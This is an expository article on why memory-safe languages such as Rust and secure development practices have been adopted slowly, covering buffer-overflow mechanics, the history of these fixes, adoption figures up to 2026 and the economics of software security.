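# Why software security practices and memory-safe languages are adopted slowly

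## What memory safety is, and how long the fixes have been known

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory that it has obtained for that purpose and that is still valid. A memory-safe language rules out or stops any other access by default. Java, Python, Go and Rust are memory-safe languages, and Ada largely is. C, which dates from the early 1970s, and its descendant C++ rely on the programmer to prevent such access. Most systems software, meaning the operating systems, browsers, drivers and network servers that other programs depend on, is written in C and C++.

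A memory error in code written in a language that isn't memory-safe can become a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what its owner does not want. Microsoft (2019) estimated that 70% of its security issues would most likely not have existed if the software had been written in Rust. Programmers have had working remedies for many of these errors since the early 1960s, but systems programmers have mostly not used them. Other secure development practices, such as automatic code checks and safe default settings, have also spread slowly.

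### A buffer overflow, byte by byte

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for data of an expected size. An overflow happens when the program writes past the end of the buffer. The following C function reserves 16 bytes for a name, copies whatever text a user has supplied into them, and prints a greeting.

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
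    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

In C, a piece of text carries no record of its length. It ends at the first byte with the value zero, and `strcpy`, the standard copying routine, copies bytes until it reaches that zero. The call doesn't include the size of `name`, so if the input is too long, `strcpy` keeps copying past the end of `name`.

The layout of the stack determines what the overflow runs into. The stack is the area of memory where a running program keeps each function's local variables and the information needed to return to the caller. In the simplest layout on a 32-bit Intel-type processor, the 16 bytes of `name` come first, followed by 4 bytes that locate the caller's own variables (the saved frame pointer) and 4 bytes that hold the return address, where execution resumes once `greet` has finished. Now suppose 24 characters arrive.

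| Bytes of the input | What lies at that place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | `name` | The text fills the buffer, as intended |
| 17 to 20 | Saved frame pointer | The caller can no longer locate its own variables |
| 21 to 24 | Return address | The sender of the text determines which instruction runs next |

(`strcpy` also writes the closing zero as a twenty-fifth byte, which makes no difference here.)

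After the copying ends, the program still prints the greeting, though it is somewhat too long. The attacker gains control only at the last instruction of `greet`, which reads the 4 bytes where the return address was stored and continues execution at the address they contain. In the classic version of the attack, the input contains machine instructions and its last 4 bytes are the address of the buffer, so the processor runs the attacker's instructions with all the rights of the program. Sixteen bytes leave little room for instructions, so attackers look for larger buffers or point the return address at useful code already in the program.

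Modern systems make memory-safety flaws harder to exploit. Compilers place a secret random value in front of the return address and check it before the function returns. Operating systems shuffle the addresses of code and data each time a program starts, and mark data as non-executable. Security engineers call these measures mitigations because they leave the flaws in place.

Reading past the end of a buffer can do as much damage as writing past it. Gaynor, in *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering* (2019), describes a program that stores to-do lists for many users. If someone requests the eleventh item of a ten-item list, a memory-safe language raises an error, whereas a C program fetches whatever is stored at that position, which may be the first item on another user's list. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, was this kind of out-of-bounds read.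 The Slammer worm of 2003 and the WannaCry attack of 2017 relied on out-of-bounds writes.

A use-after-free is an error of timing, in which a program uses memory it has already given back. For data that must outlive a single function, a C program obtains memory from a general pool and later returns it with a call to `free`. That call does not change the pointers, which are variables that still hold the old address. A mail program might free the record of a closed message while one of its menus still has a pointer to that record. The program soon reuses the same bytes for something else, perhaps the text of an incoming message written by an attacker. When the user opens the menu, the program treats those bytes as the old record. If the record included the address of a function to run, the attacker now supplies that address, with the same result as overwriting the return address. The `free`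 and the later use may be in different files written by different programmers. Memory corruption often causes a crash far from the mistake, and Gaynor, who worked on Firefox security, describes developers who study crash reports for hours to find such bugs and leave some of them unfixed for months.

### Three routes to memory safety

Run-time bounds checks prevent the overflow. The language stores the length of every array next to its contents, and the compiler adds a check that compares the requested position with that length to each access it cannot show to be in range. Such a check would have stopped `greet` with an error at the seventeenth character of the input. Each check requires a comparison and a conditional jump, and the lengths take up space. This overhead is small in most programs but can be noticeable in tight loops over large arrays. A failed check usually halts the program,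 so an attacker who can trigger the error can still knock a service offline. Gaynor considers a crash better than letting users read each other's data. Bounds checks alone do not stop a program from using a pointer to memory it has already given back.

Garbage collection prevents the second kind of error. A run-time system traces which pieces of memory the program can still reach and reclaims the rest. The programmer never calls `free`, so no pointer can outlive its data. Java, Python, Go and JavaScript all reclaim memory automatically and check bounds. The program needs more memory than it strictly uses, spends processor time on the tracing, and may pause at moments the programmer does not choose. These drawbacks matter little for a web shop but are serious for a car's brake controller or an audio driver. An operating-system kernel, which hands out memory to every other program, also has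 no layer beneath it to supply the collector.

Rust moves most of the work to the moment of compilation. Every value has exactly one owner, a variable, and when the owner goes out of scope the compiler inserts the instruction that frees the memory. Other parts of the program may borrow a reference to the value: either any number of references that only read, or a single one that may change it. No reference may outlive the owner. The compiler checks these rules across the whole program and rejects code that breaks them, as in this case:

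```rust
let list = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &list[0];    // borrow a reference to the first item
drop(list);              // give the memory back
println!("{}", first);   // use it after that
```

The equivalent in C compiles and may appear to work for years. The Rust compiler stops with an error because the third line gives `list` away while `first` still borrows from it. A finished Rust program needs no garbage collector or run-time check to prevent this kind of error, though it still checks array positions as it runs.

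The ownership rules exclude some correct programs and make it awkward for programmers to express data structures whose parts point at one another. For operations that the compiler cannot verify, such as direct access to a device, Rust has the unsafe block, a marked part of the program in which the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for the safety of some memory operations. A mistake there can cause any of the memory errors described above. The July 2019 post by Microsoft described the marking as an advantage because reviewers looking for memory errors can concentrate on those blocks. In a second post, from that November, Microsoft (2019) relayed an observation by Jeremy Fitzhardinge of Facebook that experienced C and C++ developers became comfortable with Rust in around four weeks and fairly fluent in eight. The Microsoft engineer who relayed it had found the same. These are impressions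 from people who liked the language enough to speak and write about it, not measurements across a workforce.

### Secure development practices

Teams that stay with C and C++ can still do a good deal before release through secure development practices, which are routines that prevent or find flaws. Many of these practices also apply to flaws unrelated to memory. The greeting function will serve as an example for most of them.

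In threat modelling, a team lists who might attack the program and how, ideally before anyone writes code. For `greet`, the list would include a stranger on the network who chooses both the name and its length. Code analysis tools scan the source code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as a `strcpy` into a fixed-size buffer. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs, and sooner or later one long string makes `greet` crash. Testers often combine fuzzing with a sanitizer, a special build that halts at the first stray write rather than at a later symptom. A safe default protects users who never change the settings. For example, the manufacturer ships the server with the greeting service switched off.

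Fuzzing is newer than bounds checks and garbage collection, but it dates back to at least the late 1980s, when Barton Miller and students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to the standard Unix utilities. They reported in 1990 that they had crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of them. In 2004, Microsoft made a full set of security practices like fuzzing compulsory for its products.

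Gaynor considers fuzzers, sanitizers, mitigations and splitting programs into parts with limited privileges imperative for anyone who keeps writing C and C++, but still "woefully insufficient". Browser and operating-system developers lead the field in all of these practices, yet at the 2019 Pwn2Own hacking contest, all but one of the successful attacks on their products used at least one memory-safety flaw. These results show what skilled attackers can still exploit, but they don't measure how many flaws the practices had already removed.

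### Dates of knowledge and dates of use

| Remedy | In working use by | In wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Array bounds checks | Early 1960s (ALGOL compilers) | Standard in application languages; still not the default in C and C++ |
| Garbage collection | About 1960 (Lisp) | Applications, above all since the success of Java after 1995; rare in kernels |
| Data that the processor will not execute | About 1970 (Multics) | Personal computers from the early 2000s |
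| Ownership rules checked by the compiler | 2015 (Rust 1.0) | Well under 1% of the Linux kernel in 2026 |

In 1961, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare began implementing a subset of ALGOL 60, an early high-level language, for a computer manufacturer. Under a principle he called security, the compiler should reject every program with faulty syntax, and every program it accepted should produce a result or an error message that made sense in terms of the source text. The compiled program therefore had to check each array subscript against the array's bounds.

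Hoare told the story in the 1980 Turing Award lecture, published in *Communications of the ACM* as *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (1981). Years after the compiler's release, the firm asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks for speed in production. The customers unanimously urged the firm not to provide one, according to the passage Colyer quotes in a summary of the lecture. They already knew how often subscript errors occurred in production, where an undetected one could be disastrous. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that designers and users in 1980 had still not learned the lesson, and added that in a respectable branch of engineering, omitting such checks "would have long been against the law".

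This is one supplier's recollection of its own customers, and people who had bought a compiler that checks bounds may have been unusually careful. It does show that paying customers found the overhead of bounds checks acceptable in production, on machines with a tiny fraction of today's speed.

Multics, a time-sharing operating system that MIT and its partners conceived in 1965, let many users with conflicting interests share one large computer. Tom Van Vleck, one of its developers, recalls that any user who could run a program on a mid-1960s computer could take over the machine, and that preventing this was a central design goal of Multics. The developers chose PL/I after considering several languages, including BCPL, an ancestor of C.

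Karger and Schell, who led the US Air Force's security evaluation of Multics in the 1970s, reported in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that the system's published history of security problems contained "essentially no buffer overflows". They gave much of the credit to its language, PL/I. A PL/I string always has a maximum length, and the compiled code enforces it on every copy by truncating or padding the string, even when the programmer has not enabled full checks. A PL/I version of `greet` would have stored the first 16 characters and dropped the other 8. They judged that C programmers have to work very hard to avoid buffer overflows, which are very hard to produce in PL/I.

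The hardware helped in three ways. Multics marked data as not executable, so an attacker who hijacked a return address could not use it to run their own input as code. Its memory was divided into separate segments, and an access beyond the end of one caused a fault instead of reaching the next. Its stack grew towards higher addresses, unlike those of most later machines, so an overflow ran into unused space, away from the function's own return address. Karger and Schell said these features made overflows much less likely, not impossible. Multics also ran at far fewer sites than a modern operating system, and far fewer people searched it for flaws, so its clean record is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

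It did not make Multics secure either. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck describes a meeting where the Air Force team handed over a slip of paper with Van Vleck's password on it. The team had found an obsolete entry point into the system's core that mishandled its arguments, used it to install a tool that could read any file, and copied the password file. Honeywell, the manufacturer, then added hardware that checked such arguments automatically. In 1985 Multics became the first system to receive a B2 rating under the US government's criteria for trusted computer systems.

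By then, the danger on other machines had been documented. A planning study on computer security that James Anderson delivered to the US Air Force in October 1972 described an operating-system routine that copied data for a user without properly checking the source and destination addresses. A user could exploit the routine to overwrite parts of the operating system with their own code and take control of the machine. This would now be called a buffer overflow attack. At about the same time, Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs was developing C from a descendant of BCPL, and in 1973 he and Ken Thompson rewrote the Unix operating system in C.

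The attack reached the public sixteen years after Anderson's study. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that is usually estimated to have spread to about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. One way it broke into machines was through a Unix service that reported who was logged on. The service read each request into a 512-byte buffer with `gets`, a C routine that, like `strcpy`, has no parameter for the buffer's size. Morris's program sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes overwrote the return address. Programmers fixed the service within days, but the C standards committee did not remove `gets` from the language until 2011.

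Mitigations also spread slowly. Karger and Schell noted in 2002 that the processors in ordinary personal computers had long offered a way to forbid the execution of data, but that many operating systems had begun to use it only "quite recently". Multics had used this kind of protection about thirty years earlier. For a time, the US Defense Department required its software to be written in Ada, a largely memory-safe language, but commercial systems programmers stayed with C and then C++.

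The practical fix for use-after-free is more recent. Garbage collection is as old as bounds checks, but developers of kernels, drivers and small devices could seldom accept it, and for decades they had no practical alternative. Researchers at AT&T and Cornell attempted one in the early 2000s with Cyclone, a safe dialect of C that was never used outside research. Rust, developed at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was the first production-ready language to offer memory safety without a garbage collector and with the speed of C. Its first stable release came in May 2015, and GeekWire's *Orange crabs in the machine* reported on the tenth anniversary. Kernel developers could therefore have had protection against overflows at any time in the past sixty years, but they have had a practical way to prevent use-after-free for only eleven.

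### Where adoption stands in late 2026

Application software moved to memory-safe languages long ago. Companies usually write new websites, phone apps and accounting systems in JavaScript, Python, Java, C#, Kotlin or Swift, all of which are memory-safe by default. Gaynor wrote in 2019 that the same was true of nearly every language except C, C++ and assembly. But the standard Python interpreter is written in C, the JavaScript engines in browsers are mostly C++, and both run on operating systems written in C and C++. A flaw in this underlying software exposes the memory-safe program running on it.

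Linux, the kernel inside Android phones and most servers, is the best-documented case because anyone can count its lines. Vaughan-Nichols's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (2026) reports that version 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026 with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), using counts from the tracking site rusted-kernel.com, puts the kernel's Rust at 120,019 lines out of 31 million, or 0.39%. More than half of those lines are vendored, meaning copied in from outside libraries. The Rust written for the kernel itself comes to about 56,000 lines, less than 0.2% of the total. Two weeks later, Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) relayed a separate count with a similar total, 31.4 million lines.

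The growth rate is harder to determine because people count in different ways. *Lines by C vs Rust* (2026) is a February exchange on LWN, a news site for kernel developers. In it, Miguel Ojeda, who leads the project that brings Rust into the kernel, reported that the Rust code had more than quadrupled in a year without any vendored code. Botmonster Tech reports that the total has grown 24.6-fold since Linux 6.1, released in December 2022. Both increases started from a very small base.

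Nearly all the Rust in the Linux kernel is new code. Ojeda's project, Rust for Linux, keeps a list of the language's users in the official kernel. Most are drivers, including two for graphics processors, two for network hardware and one for Binder, which Android programs use to exchange messages. Some parts of the kernel now accept new drivers only in Rust. In December 2025, after five years of sometimes fierce debate, the leading maintainers agreed that the language was no longer an experiment. Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'* quoted one participant as saying there had been "zero pushback". Rust drivers can reach ordinary users only if Linux distributions enable the language in their kernels. The project's slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference that month announced that Debian, one of the main distributions, had done so and would keep Rust enabled in its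 next stable release.

Microsoft has moved further toward Rust in its policy than in its code. In September 2022 Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, publicly advised against using C and C++ for new projects and recommended Rust where a garbage collector was not an option. The company announced an investment of about $10 million in Rust that year, and in 2023 it put the first Rust-based kernel features into a preview of Windows 11, according to ITPro. In September 2026 Victor Ciura, an engineer on its Rust tools, wrote in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that Rust now ranked with C++, C# and TypeScript among the best-supported languages for internal development.

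"Tier-1" describes the support a Microsoft team receives if it chooses Rust: secure builds of the compiler, debugging and testing tools, and a prepared path through the company's security requirements. It does not measure how much Rust the company uses. A closer measure is Ciura's figure of more than 100 project repositories that build with Microsoft's new version of the Rust compiler, though Ciura did not say how many repositories Microsoft has in all. The new compiler shares its final stage with the company's C++ compiler, so programs that mix the two languages can use the same tools. Ciura wrote that C++ "still dominates after decades of development" and that many systems would use both languages for years. A teardown of Windows 11 cited by Botmonster Tech found Rust in only six components, one of them from another company, and Microsoft has no plan to rewrite the whole system.

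Android follows the same pattern on a larger scale. It has about 5 million lines of Rust alongside its older C and C++, and memory-safety flaws make up a falling share of its vulnerabilities. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code, has moved one small subsystem to Rust so far. It will require Rust from version 3.0, which has no release date yet.

Complete replacement of working code remains uncommon, but Botmonster Tech lists four cases from 2026. Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, finished replacing its basic command-line tools with Rust versions in release 26.10. Cloudflare, which carries a sizeable share of the world's web traffic, is retiring an older proxy built on NGINX, a C program. The developers of Bun, a system for running JavaScript, ported 535,496 lines from Zig, a newer language that still requires programmers to manage memory by hand. GitHub's port of its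 Copilot runtime is the largest, at more than 800,000 lines, but the old version was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe.

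## The view that the market does not reward secure software

One explanation for the slow adoption of secure practices is that a software company pays the whole cost of preventing flaws but receives only a small part of the benefit. It will then prevent too few of them, even if its engineers know how to prevent more. Ignorance cannot explain why so much systems software still lacks array bounds checks, because commercial compilers were already performing them in the early 1960s.

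In *Why Information Security is Hard*, presented at a security conference in December 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalled that his conversations with the economist Hal Varian began in 2000 with a puzzle about cash-machine fraud and led to the first workshop on security economics in 2002. The diagnosis has changed little since then. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, found two standard market failures in many areas of cybersecurity: costs that fall on outsiders, and buyers who know less than sellers.

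### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who decides. The usual example is a factory that dumps sludge into a river, harming the people downstream. Varian saw the same pattern in early 2000, when attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The owners of the hijacked computers lost very little. As Anderson relayed the point, using sums meant only as illustrations, a user might happily spend $100 to protect a computer from attack but hardly $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft.

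In 2010, a network of hijacked computers called Rustock sent about a third of the world's spam. It earned its operators about $3.5 million, while the world spent about $1 billion fighting spam. Anderson and several colleagues later concluded that every dollar the operators earned cost everyone else about a hundred dollars.

A software vendor, like the owner of a hijacked computer, bears only part of the harm that its poor security causes. When attackers exploit a flaw in its product, the vendor pays for a patch and loses some reputation, while its customers lose data, money or working time. The harm can also reach people who are not customers. In 2017, attackers stole the credit records of 143 million people from the American credit bureau Equifax. Moore lists others who stood to lose, including the people in the records, banks and healthcare organisations exposed to more fraud, and the US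 government, because the records included the finances of employees with security clearances. The attackers had used a flaw in Apache Struts, a free library whose developers bore almost none of this harm. Equifax had also left a published patch uninstalled for about two months, so the vendor is not always the only party that could have prevented the harm.

An invented example shows how this affects a decision to release a product. A vendor could ship now, or it could first remove the most dangerous flaws. Removing them would cost $10 million in engineering and, because of the delay, $20 million in lost early sales. It would avert $100 million of expected harm to the vendor, its customers and everyone else. For all of them together, $30 million is a good price. But if the vendor bears only 5% of the harm, prevention saves it $5 million and costs it $30 million, so it ships now. If the vendor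 bears a share *s* of the harm, prevention pays only when

*s* × $100 million > $30 million,

which means a share above 30%.

*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticizes some analysts for inferring a market failure whenever they observe an externality, which it calls "a colossal error". In the example above, a vendor that bore 40% of the harm would remove the flaws in its own interest, even though 60% of the benefit would go to others. An externality therefore leaves flaws in place only when the vendor's own share of the benefit is too small to cover the cost of removing them.

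### The race to ship

The $20 million in lost early sales is the largest cost in the example, and Anderson's 2001 paper explains why it can be so large in software. The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing, so the vendor with the most customers can spread the initial cost over the most copies. Many programs also become more valuable as more people use them. For example, developers write applications for the most popular operating system, and those applications attract more users. Customers who have bought add-ons and trained their staff also find it expensive to leave. In economic theory, a vendor's customers are worth roughly what it would cost all of them to switch. If a million customers would each have to spend $200 to move to a rival, they are worth about $200 million to the vendor that signs them up first.

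Under these conditions, Anderson argued, the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational. Strict security can also slow a vendor's growth by making more work for the outside developers whose applications the vendor needs. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Anderson later attributed Windows' insecurity to Microsoft's need to win over developers in its contests with the Mac and OS/2, rather than to careless engineers.

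If this view is right, vendors should invest in security once they dominate their market. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, expected a dominant vendor to add more security than its customers need, in a form that makes it harder for them to leave. Moore gives Windows as the example. Microsoft already dominated the market when it released Windows XP with many serious holes, and it then invested heavily in security for the next version, Vista, which came out late and over budget. The company made its secure development practices compulsory in 2004, which fits this timing. But several destructive worms, including Slammer, had hit its products in the previous three years, and they could have led a company with no such strategy to make the same decision.

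The race to market explains missing access controls and skipped tests better than it explains the choice of C. Programmers generally finish an application sooner in Python or Java than in C, partly because they don't have to manage memory by hand. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose a memory-safe language, and most application developers have chosen one. In systems software, where garbage collection was often unacceptable, companies could usually ship soonest by staying with the language their code, tools and staff already used.

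### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

If customers bear most of the harm, they should be willing to pay more for a safer product. In the release example, an extra $25 million in revenue would let the vendor break even, and customers who expected to lose much more than that would gain by paying it. George Akerlof's 1970 theory of the market for lemons explains why customers may still not pay more.

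Anderson illustrated the theory with a used-car market of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer has an even chance of getting either kind, so a car is worth the average of the two values, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars refuse to sell. Buyers realise that only lemons are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000. No good cars are sold, although buyers would have paid $3,000 for one they could recognise.

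The result depends on the lowest price that owners of good cars will accept. If that price had been $1,900, they would have sold at $2,000 and the market would have survived. The theory therefore applies most strongly where quality is expensive to provide and hard to see.

Software often meets both conditions. A buyer who compared the C function `greet` from the previous section with a Rust version would see the same greeting from both. Few buyers receive the source code of a commercial product, and fewer could search millions of lines for flaws. According to Moore, they judge products by what they can assess, such as the price and the user interface, and developers concentrate on those things. *Information Security Economics*, by Anderson and Moore, gives the example of antivirus software, where customers who cannot tell a good product from a bad one might as well pay $10 as $20.

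Anderson and Moore pointed out that software can be worse than a lemons market such as used cars, where the seller at least knows the product's faults. Even the vendor does not know how secure its software is, so an honest vendor cannot reliably advertise its security. *Crumbling bridges* extends the argument from new products to maintenance: when nobody can see how well a supplier maintains its software, both vendors and buyers gain in the short run by spending as little as possible on it.

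Independent certification might solve the problem, depending on who pays for it. The US government did its own evaluations under the criteria by which Multics earned its B2 rating in 1985, and it relied on the results. Under the Common Criteria, a later international scheme, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. Anderson argued that this encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient evaluator, and had found the scheme unsatisfactory in each of about half a dozen disputed cases. One would expect to find failures in disputed cases, so these don't show how the scheme performed in general.

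The lemons theory does not easily explain the choice of programming language, because language is much easier to check than security as a whole. An auditor with access to the code can find out in a day how much of a product is in C or Rust. A vendor could state the proportion in its sales material, and a large customer could ask for it. The theory better explains why vendors neglect practices that leave little trace in the product, such as threat modelling. Even when buyers know which language a product uses, they may not know what it means for their own risk, although Hoare's customers in the 1960s had learned this from errors in their own production runs.

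### Licences that disclaim liability

Courts could make vendors bear more of the harm from insecure software by ordering them to pay compensation, but vendors write their licences to prevent this. A typical licence supplies the software "as is", excludes every warranty it legally can, and caps damages at the price of the product or a similarly small sum.

In 2000, the Supreme Court of Washington State upheld a software licence that limited the vendor's liability to the fee the customer had paid. The customer, a construction company called Mortenson, had used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for a hospital project, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The court enforced the limit even though Timberline already knew of the bug and had supplied a corrected version to some other customers.

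A more recent case began in July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike made its Windows driver read past the end of an array. This memory error crashed about 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, at most 2% of Delta's figure. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed its claim of gross negligence to proceed, so such caps give vendors strong but not absolute protection.

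Third parties have not agreed to any licence, but they face other obstacles to suing. They must show which flaw caused their loss, and American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. Few victims sue, even when the defendant would be the company that lost their data. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* (Anwar, Khormali and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Romanosky and colleagues in which only 4% of reported American data breaches led to a federal lawsuit, and about half of those suits succeeded.

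The table shows how the invented release decision responds to changes in these conditions.

| Condition | What prevention brings the vendor | What it costs the vendor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor bears 5% of the harm | $5m | $30m | Ship now |
| Same share, but delay loses no sales | $5m | $10m | Ship now |
| Same share, but buyers recognise the safer version and pay $30m more for it | $35m | $30m | Remove the flaws |
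| Vendor must pay for 40% of the harm | $40m | $30m | Remove the flaws |

With these numbers, ending the race to market would not be enough on its own. Either informed buyers or liability would be.

### What share prices reveal about the vendor's share

Data on who bears the losses are scarce. Moore notes that many companies do not disclose attacks unless the law requires it, and that those that do tend to avoid discussing the cost. Economists have therefore turned to share prices. In an event study, they estimate how a company's share price would have moved without a piece of news, usually based on how the whole market moved around that date. They attribute the difference between this estimate and the actual movement to the news.

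*Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) applied this method to about 150 announcements. The vendor's shares fell by 0.6% on average, or about $860 million of market value per announcement. The fall was larger if the vendor had no patch ready. This is evidence against the view that the market ignores security. If investors reliably imposed a penalty of that size, vendors would have had good reason to spend heavily on prevention twenty years ago.

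Other researchers found smaller effects. Hovav and D'Arcy detected no significant reaction to vulnerabilities. Anwar and colleagues took all 101,580 flaws listed in the US national database up to May 2018, used a neural network to predict the vendors' share prices, and compared the predictions with actual prices over three days. The effect varied by industry. For Microsoft, Oracle, Apple and Adobe, each with thousands of flaws, the 95% confidence intervals include zero on all three days, so the data do not show that an ordinary flaw moved their share prices. When the researchers looked only at flaws reported in the press, prices fell in almost every case. Telang and Wattal had drawn many of their announcements from newspapers, which may explain why they found a larger penalty.

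*Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (Ottonello and Rizzo, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of an externality because it measures the effect of software flaws on customers as well as vendors. It matches flaws disclosed between 2006 and 2023 in the products of 66 software companies with those companies' US-listed customers.

| Whose shares | Event | Period | Change relative to expectation |
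|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Disclosure of a flaw in its product | 3 days | −0.22% to −0.27% |
| Customer | Disclosure of a flaw in a supplier's product | 3 days | No significant change |
| Customer | Disclosure of a flaw in a supplier's product | Following quarter | −0.6% to −0.8% |
| Customer | Attack through such a flaw | 3 days | −1.08% to −1.28% |

Customers exposed to a flaw also suffered more attacks in the following quarter, invested less and had slower sales growth. Exposure predicted attacks that the researchers could trace to software flaws but not attacks with other causes, and minor flaws had no effect. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise just because careless companies choose careless suppliers.

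The study's figures allow a rough calculation for the release decision. The average vendor had 58 listed customers. If the vendor and each customer had the same market value, and the vendor lost 0.25% while each customer lost 0.7%, the vendor would bear about 0.6% of the total loss. The true share is probably higher, since a company like Microsoft is worth far more than most of its customers. The study also counted a company as exposed if it bought anything from the vendor, whether or not it used the flawed product. Many of the flaws came from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers had already exploited, so the estimates describe unusually dangerous ones. But even if the vendor's share were twenty times as large, it would be about 12%, far below the 30% that the example requires.

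Percentages can also make the vendor's loss look smaller than it is. A fall of 0.25% costs the shareholders of a trillion-dollar company $2.5 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of prevention. But large vendors probably don't lose this much each time. Microsoft accounts for 332 of the flaws in the study, and 332 separate falls of that size would have cut its value by more than half relative to the market. Part of the discrepancy arises because some flaws were disclosed on the same day. Investors in a large vendor probably also expect regular flaws and react only to the exceptional ones.

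The older estimates may be less certain than they appear, because earlier event studies generally did not correct for the tendency of share prices to move together and to fluctuate more around cyber incidents. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, found an average share-price loss of 0.89% among companies that suffered incidents between 2012 and 2022, but the loss was no longer statistically significant after these corrections. Data breaches were an exception, with a significant average loss of 1.3%. The study did not measure losses to the companies' software suppliers.

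Investors can react much more strongly to a spectacular failure. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value in the weeks after its faulty update, but by February 2025 they were trading above their level before the update.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Free software has no sales price through which users could reward security, and everyone who uses it benefits from every improvement. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who don't pay. OpenSSL, the encryption library in which researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, closely fits this definition. Banks, shops, governments and most of the largest internet companies relied on it to protect their traffic.

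Very few of OpenSSL's users paid for it. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote in April 2014 that it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. The foundation behind it earned the rest of its money from consulting and support contracts and had never taken in $1 million in a year. Marquess thought the library needed at least six full-time developers, but it had only one, and contract work took up much of that person's attention.

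A volunteer had contributed the faulty code at the end of 2011. The new feature let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender stated the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check this against the text it received. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was in the adjacent memory, which could include passwords and the server's private encryption key. A reviewer missed the error, and it remained in released versions for two years. The internet survey company Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites using encryption were vulnerable when the flaw was made public.

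Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian that predicts this kind of neglect. When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as it does with testing, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and everyone else relies on it. Each user of OpenSSL would have received only a tiny share of the benefit from a careful review, so each could reasonably leave it to someone else. Security can also depend on the least careful contributor, because one programmer's mistake can expose every user. In that case, a project becomes less secure as more people write code for it. A language that checks bounds automatically reduces this danger, because the checks don't depend on each programmer's care.

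Funding came quickly after Heartbleed. Individuals donated about $9,000 within roughly a week. Before the end of April, the Linux Foundation had persuaded 13 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, to each give at least $100,000 a year for three years. The total of $3.9 million was for OpenSSL and other neglected projects, and the fund was soon paying two OpenSSL developers to work full time.

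These sums were trivial for the donors, which suggests that they had not given earlier because nobody had organised the payment. The donations paid for more review and testing, but OpenSSL is still written in C. In November 2022 its developers fixed another buffer overflow, which let an attacker overwrite four bytes of the stack.

### Platform owners that moved first

Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which are among the largest companies in the market, were early to invest in Rust, although no law required them to. That would be odd if the market did not reward secure software.

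The release example suggests that these companies moved early because they bear an unusually large share of the harm from their own flaws. Cloudflare runs its proxy on its own servers, so if the program fails, its own network fails. Google and Microsoft pay to investigate, patch and distribute fixes for products with more than a billion users, and they run much of the same software in their own data centres. Their share of the harm may well exceed the threshold. If so, the early movers support the economic view, which predicts that companies will invest in prevention when they would otherwise pay for the damage.

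The companies' investment in Rust does not fit every part of this view. Anderson and Moore expected dominant vendors to add security to lock in their customers. Rust inside an operating system does not lock customers in, because they cannot see it and competitors can use the same free compiler. The companies' wish to reduce their own costs explains the investment much better.

A simpler explanation is that the companies that moved first are rich, employ many specialists and can afford to experiment. A fair test would compare companies with similar resources that bear different shares of the harm, but no such study has settled the matter. Without such a test, the economic view can be made to fit almost any outcome, because a company's decision to adopt a safer language or not can always be attributed to how much of the harm it bore.

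The timing of adoption is also a problem for this view. Microsoft had dominated desktop computing and paid for its own patches for about two decades before it began to recommend Rust. Its incentives did not change abruptly in those years, but Rust became mature enough for large projects.

The idea that software makers neglect security because others bear the harm explains the history of Ada even less well. A defence ministry suffers directly when its own weapons or communications fail, so it bears far more of the harm than an ordinary vendor does. Yet the US Defense Department gave up its Ada requirement in 1997. By then, the commercial tools, ready-made components and trained programmers it wanted to use were concentrated in C and C++.

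## The view that existing code makes switching too costly

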